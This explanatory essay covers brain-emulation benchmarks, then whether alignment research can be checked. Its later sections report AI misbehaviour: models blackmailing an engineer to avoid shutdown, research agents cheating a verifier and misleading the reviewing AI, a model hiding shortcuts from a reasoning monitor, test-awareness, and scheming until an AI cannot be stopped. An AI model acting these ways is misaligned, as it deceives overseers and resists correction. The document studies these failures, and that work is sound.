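*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of how well models predict activity across a whole brain. The researchers filmed 71,721 neurons in a young zebrafish for about two hours while it watched nine kinds of moving pattern or light. A model is given either the last 4 or the last 256 images from the recording, taken about a second apart, and has to predict each neuron's activity over the next 30 seconds. Its score is the average error. The researchers kept one of the nine conditions out of the training data to test how well models predict activity in a condition they weren't trained on.

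Most models beat a baseline that predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. A second baseline predicts each neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same pattern. When models received only four images and had to predict 30 seconds ahead, just 53 of 120 runs beat this second baseline.

With more images, a simple model that predicted each neuron's activity only from its own past did about as well as more elaborate ones. So the best models made little use of how neurons affect one another, which is what an emulation most needs to capture. Errors also tended to be larger in a region that probably helps with learning and memory. Nobody knows how much better a model could do, because brains are partly random and even a perfect model would make some errors.

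The Sensorium competition set a similar task using data from mice, asking entrants to predict how neurons in the visual cortex would respond to videos. In 2023 the winning model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.29 with the recorded responses, and about 0.22 for unfamiliar kinds of video. A mouse's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same video, so even a perfect model wouldn't reach 1. The data covered less than 0.1% of the neurons in a mouse's brain.

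Researchers often call a model that predicts one brain's responses a digital twin. Stanford University plans to build one for the human brain, using data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

Because a computer can score these predictions quickly, AI can improve them by trial and error. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) used a search similar to AlphaEvolve's to write prediction programs. Their system reached expert level on ZAPBench and other tasks, but they distinguish this from scientific discovery, which requires understanding causes.

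*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested how much that distinction matters. The test used an artificial zebrafish with a simulated body and a simple brain circuit of 36 units. The circuit's true workings were known because people had designed it. The researchers had an AI search for programs that predicted the circuit's activity while the fish watched three kinds of moving pattern, then tested the programs on a fourth.

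The best program's average error on familiar patterns was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods. It did much worse on the new pattern, and its internal connections were wrong. The researchers then repeated the search, telling the AI which units were connected but not how strongly. The best program from this search did much better on the new pattern. It also recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory, and roughly how strong they were. Its error in describing the connections was more than 30 times smaller.

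This is encouraging for emulation because it suggests that combining wiring maps with recordings can reveal properties that neither shows alone. But 36 perfectly recorded units are far easier to work with than a real brain.

In the same experiment, the true circuit predicted worse than the simple recent-average baseline when the researchers gave it no information about what the fish was seeing. Scoring models by prediction alone can therefore rank the correct explanation below a crude guess if the benchmark leaves out important inputs. ZAPBench lets models use information about what the fish saw, but not about everything it smelled, heard or felt. Its organisers are mapping the same fish's wiring, which should help them identify the neurons that bring in this information.

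### Fly models built from wiring

Other researchers start with a connectome and simulate its activity. In a simple version, each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. If neuron A has 40 synapses onto B and 4 onto C, the model might treat A's effect on B as ten times as strong as its effect on C. Models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, so wiring alone contains a surprising amount of information.

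In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model like this to a simulated fly body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the virtual fly walks, turns and grooms itself, and puts the accuracy of its behaviour at 91%. But the fly can't form memories, because its connections never change. An emulated researcher with the same limitation couldn't learn from an experiment or remember an argument.

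AI has made this kind of modelling much faster. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), a master's student used GPT-6 to get a mapped fly brain flying in the game Minecraft within two days. Mapping the brain had taken ten years.

*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a deliberately absurd test in which Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that turned the worm's signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the trained network had evidently learned to produce the walking itself. Realistic walking is therefore not enough to show that a fly model is right, though this doesn't mean that every fly model works for the wrong reasons.

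### What would show that an emulation is faithful?

Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to cover behaviour and responses to controlled changes as well as predictions of activity. For instance, biologists could silence the same neuron in a living fly and in its model, then compare the results. No standard test of this kind exists yet.

Another possible test is whether models preserve memories. A laboratory could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a different one, then scan their brains without telling the modellers which was which. If the models avoided the right smells, they would have preserved something the flies had learned. This would be a blind test like CASP, with ground truth that is easy to produce, but each fly would need its own connectome. At the male fly's scanning rate, 20 flies would take 140 microscope-years.

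Using emulations for alignment would require much more, because it depends on copying a particular person's judgement. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers would have to collect the person's answers beforehand. They might ask thousands of questions and repeat some of them months later. If the person gave the same answer 85% of the time, a faithful copy should agree with the person about as often. But a language model trained on enough of the person's writing might also pass this test, for the same reason that the diary model can sound like its author.

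Even a much better test would not cover the most important situation, which in Arbital's example is copies living through a century in a few days. No living person has experienced this, so there is no correct answer to compare the copies with. An emulation is also a simulator, and errors too small to notice in an afternoon's conversation might change a copy's motives over what feels like decades.

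### Could neuroscience help make AI safe?

A more modest proposal is to study how brains work and apply the lessons to AI, without copying any individual's brain. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a neuroscientist's essay in The Transmitter, suggests three ways this could help.

Adding noise too faint for people to see to a photograph of a chihuahua can make an AI confidently classify the dog as a microwave. Larger models and datasets haven't solved this problem, so finding out why people aren't fooled might help make AI more robust. Studying the brain might also show researchers how to build AI that does what people mean, because humans are good at interpreting vague instructions and balancing several goals. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying complex networks of neurons, and some of their methods may help researchers understand what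 happens inside an AI.

The essay concedes that humans aren't inherently safe and that scientists understand little about many of the abilities that matter most. Nobody knows, for example, exactly why people resist faint noise in images, and they don't always resist it. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google found that images altered to fool AI also misled people who saw them for only a fraction of a second.

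Another worry is that the same research could make AI more capable. Neuroscience has already contributed to reinforcement learning and image-recognition networks. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, thinks the risk depends on what scientists work out about the brain first. He wants to understand the innate drives behind human kindness and social behaviour, because developers might build something similar into an AI. He is much more wary of publishing how the brain learns, since that could help people build powerful AI before they know how to give it good motives.

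The three ideas also differ in how easily researchers could check them. A new defence against altered images takes little time to test, because a computer can generate thousands of attacks and count how many succeed. Checking whether an AI has something like human kindness is much harder, because an AI could pretend to be kind.

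## Can alignment research itself be checked cheaply?

Researchers can easily measure many known faults in today's AI models, and in 2026 AI agents became good at fixing them. But nobody has a safe way to check whether an AI far more capable than today's will behave well. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment has "no source of ground truth" to train on. Their claim fits the cases that worry them most, but it is too broad for the whole field.

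| Alignment work | Best available check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known fault in a current model | Tests that the developers kept out of training | The model may behave well only on tests |
| Proving that a system meets a specification | Proof checker | Somebody has to supply the specification and a model of the world |
| Choosing which research to do | Expert opinion | Experts often disagree |
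| Predicting how a much more capable AI will behave | None that is safe | The error may appear only after release |

### Fixing faults that a computer can measure

Many faults in language models have public tests. A tester can measure sycophancy, for example, by stating false beliefs and counting how often the model agrees. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used such tests in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to find out whether AI agents can do alignment research. They covered ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and helping with harmful requests.

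For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small open model, meaning one that anyone can download. Each agent repeated the same steps for up to 48 hours:

1. It read the earlier results and proposed a training method.
2. A separate AI read the code and rejected it if it broke the rules, for instance by using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
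3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. Another program scored the result on three to five tests and posted it where all the agents could see it.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%, so it gets 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which for two tests is the square root of the two scores multiplied together. Two scores of 0.5 give 0.5, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.3, so a method couldn't rank high by doing well on one test alone.

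Chen and colleagues also kept one test per fault hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations with an AI auditor, the trained models showed less of the fault in almost every comparison. Agents that optimised for a single test, rather than several, didn't find methods that worked more widely.

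Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for that long cost about $130, excluding the training chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how well the winning method works. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so a lack of human guidance doesn't seem to have limited them.

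In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score with the AI auditor to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising the auditor's score, the result is weaker evidence than a hidden test would have been.

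Some agents also tried to exploit the verifier. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed the code. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and more determined cheating might have succeeded.

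### What happens when developers train on the test

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model reads a fictional company's email. It learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour, measuring progress with the blackmail test and two similar ones.

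Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

But training on situations so close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had relied on the blackmail test alone, it would no longer have detected the problem, even though much of it remained.

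Another dataset, in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better although it looked much less like the test. It matched the best result on the blackmail test with about 1/28 as much text, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues could tell the two kinds of training apart only because they had audits that the training didn't imitate. Alignment research therefore has some ground truth like the kind CASP provides for proteins, as long as developers keep part of it out of training.

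Developers can also lose a warning sign by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to fake a program's output because the real task is too hard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

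In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently, without mentioning them in its reasoning. A 26% rise would bring the total to 126, about 46 of them silent. Someone counting suspicious phrases would have seen a large improvement, even though the number of silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of suspicious language stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in other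 models.

A further problem with alignment tests, which protein tests don't have, is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It advises readers to consider the results alongside OpenAI's findings on the model's awareness of tests.

### Can experts tell good research from bad?

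Before running an experiment, researchers have to decide whether it is worth running, and no program can score that decision. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers rated them, four to a proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

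Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time for the remaining 92 pairs.

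Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, agreed with the chosen answer 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored close to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the best models at general agent tasks. Fable 5 scored only 48% on a low-effort setting, in which it reasons more briefly. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the ranking means little. But the results suggest that skill at checkable tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to judging research.

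Part of the models' weakness looks fixable. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question, and judges were told not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but the models often did. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about 23% on the other 18 pairs. A commenter on the forum post *TASTE* objects that the comparison was unfair to both sides, since the human raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 couldn't search the web.

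Even a perfect score would only show that a model agrees with experts, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Experts can agree on something false. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recall in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible substance that was supposed to carry light. Einstein would have lost marks for abandoning the aether on a test that measured agreement with those physicists.

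### Can proofs replace judgement?

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach that relies on proof rather than expert opinion. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

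The specification for an AI that controls an insulin pump might require the patient's blood sugar to stay within a certain range, and the world model would contain equations for how insulin, food and exercise affect it. A proof checker such as Lean could then confirm a proof that the AI's doses always keep blood sugar within the range. But if the patient catches an infection that makes insulin less effective, and the equations leave this out, the patient may be in danger even though the proof is still valid.

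AI has made proofs much easier to write, as the Fermat project showed. The specification and the world model are still hard, but they are manageable for some machines. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that within a certain range of distances and speeds, the system would not report that all was clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Engineers could define this danger with a few numbers, and each network had only 300 artificial neurons.

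A general AI assistant affects the world mostly through people who read what it writes, and nobody has equations that predict how they will react. For an AI that designs drugs, an adequate world model would have to predict each drug's effects in patients, which companies currently learn from clinical trials. Because the world model is a simulator, the guarantee depends on the model's largest error across all the situations the AI can bring about. A more capable AI can bring about more situations that the model's designers didn't consider.

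Supporters hope AI will help scientists write world models, starting with limited systems such as electricity grids. People would still have to check that the models and specifications mean what they should. That is hard even in pure mathematics, where few people have carefully read the AI-written definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

### Claims about AI systems that don't exist yet

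Bowkis and his coauthors at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies the next and helps estimate the chance that it is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers release the new agents, which then study their successors. Bowkis and his coauthors argue that this plan could go disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

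Developers can't put a possibly dangerous AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine the evidence, much of which may depend on the same assumption.

A shared assumption can greatly weaken the evidence from many studies. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and researchers run ten studies of it. Each study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the AI is safe and 30% of the time if it is scheming. If all ten are reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming is about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a flawed assumption that makes them reassuring whether or not the AI is safe. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 5. Ten more studies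 with the same possible flaw would hardly help.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research. If developers train agents to win reviewers' approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it.

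Undetected errors are also more dangerous in alignment research than in most sciences, as Soares argued. Belief in the aether harmed nobody before Michelson and Morley's 1887 measurements helped end it, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI.

One possible remedy is to break a difficult judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue about an answer until a person can settle it by judging a single point. But some of these smaller judgements will still be hard, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods can't properly combine uncertain answers that depend on the same assumptions. Developers could also train agents on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of honesty tests. But this training may not help if those tests don't measure honesty well.

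Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these remedies on research projects completed after an agent's training cutoff. Much as in CASP, the right answers would exist but the agent couldn't have seen them. Unlike TASTE, this test would directly measure how well agents judge unfinished research, though only on questions that researchers have since answered.

### Will the checkable part grow to cover what matters?

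Researchers keep turning surprising faults into measurable ones, which is some reason for optimism. Blackmail became a standard test after Anthropic discovered it, and Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on it. Chen and colleagues want to speed this up with a tool that turns a few examples of a new fault into a reliable test. They also suggest training a model to predict the faults of the next generation of models from the faults and training of earlier generations.

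Researchers may also learn to measure the causes of faults. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for calculating which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. If the method works for traits such as scheming, developers could change the training that encourages those traits instead of waiting for each new symptom to appear.

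But nobody can build a test for a fault until somebody suspects it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its plans. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

Testing could also become slower. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each took only half an hour to train. Some serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each trial took two days, five agents each running one trial at a time would need 60 days to test 150 methods. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

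The hardest part of checking alignment research is finding out how well its tests predict an AI's later behaviour. Drug companies can estimate how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients because many drugs have gone through clinical trials. To make the same estimate for today's alignment tests, developers would need to release several AIs capable of escaping human control and record which ones escaped.

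If AI keeps improving in steps, developers can compare their predictions about each new model with what it does. A long run of accurate predictions would be some reason to trust the next model, but all of them would be about models that people could still correct. A scheming AI would have a reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped, so the record might look just as good shortly before a disaster.
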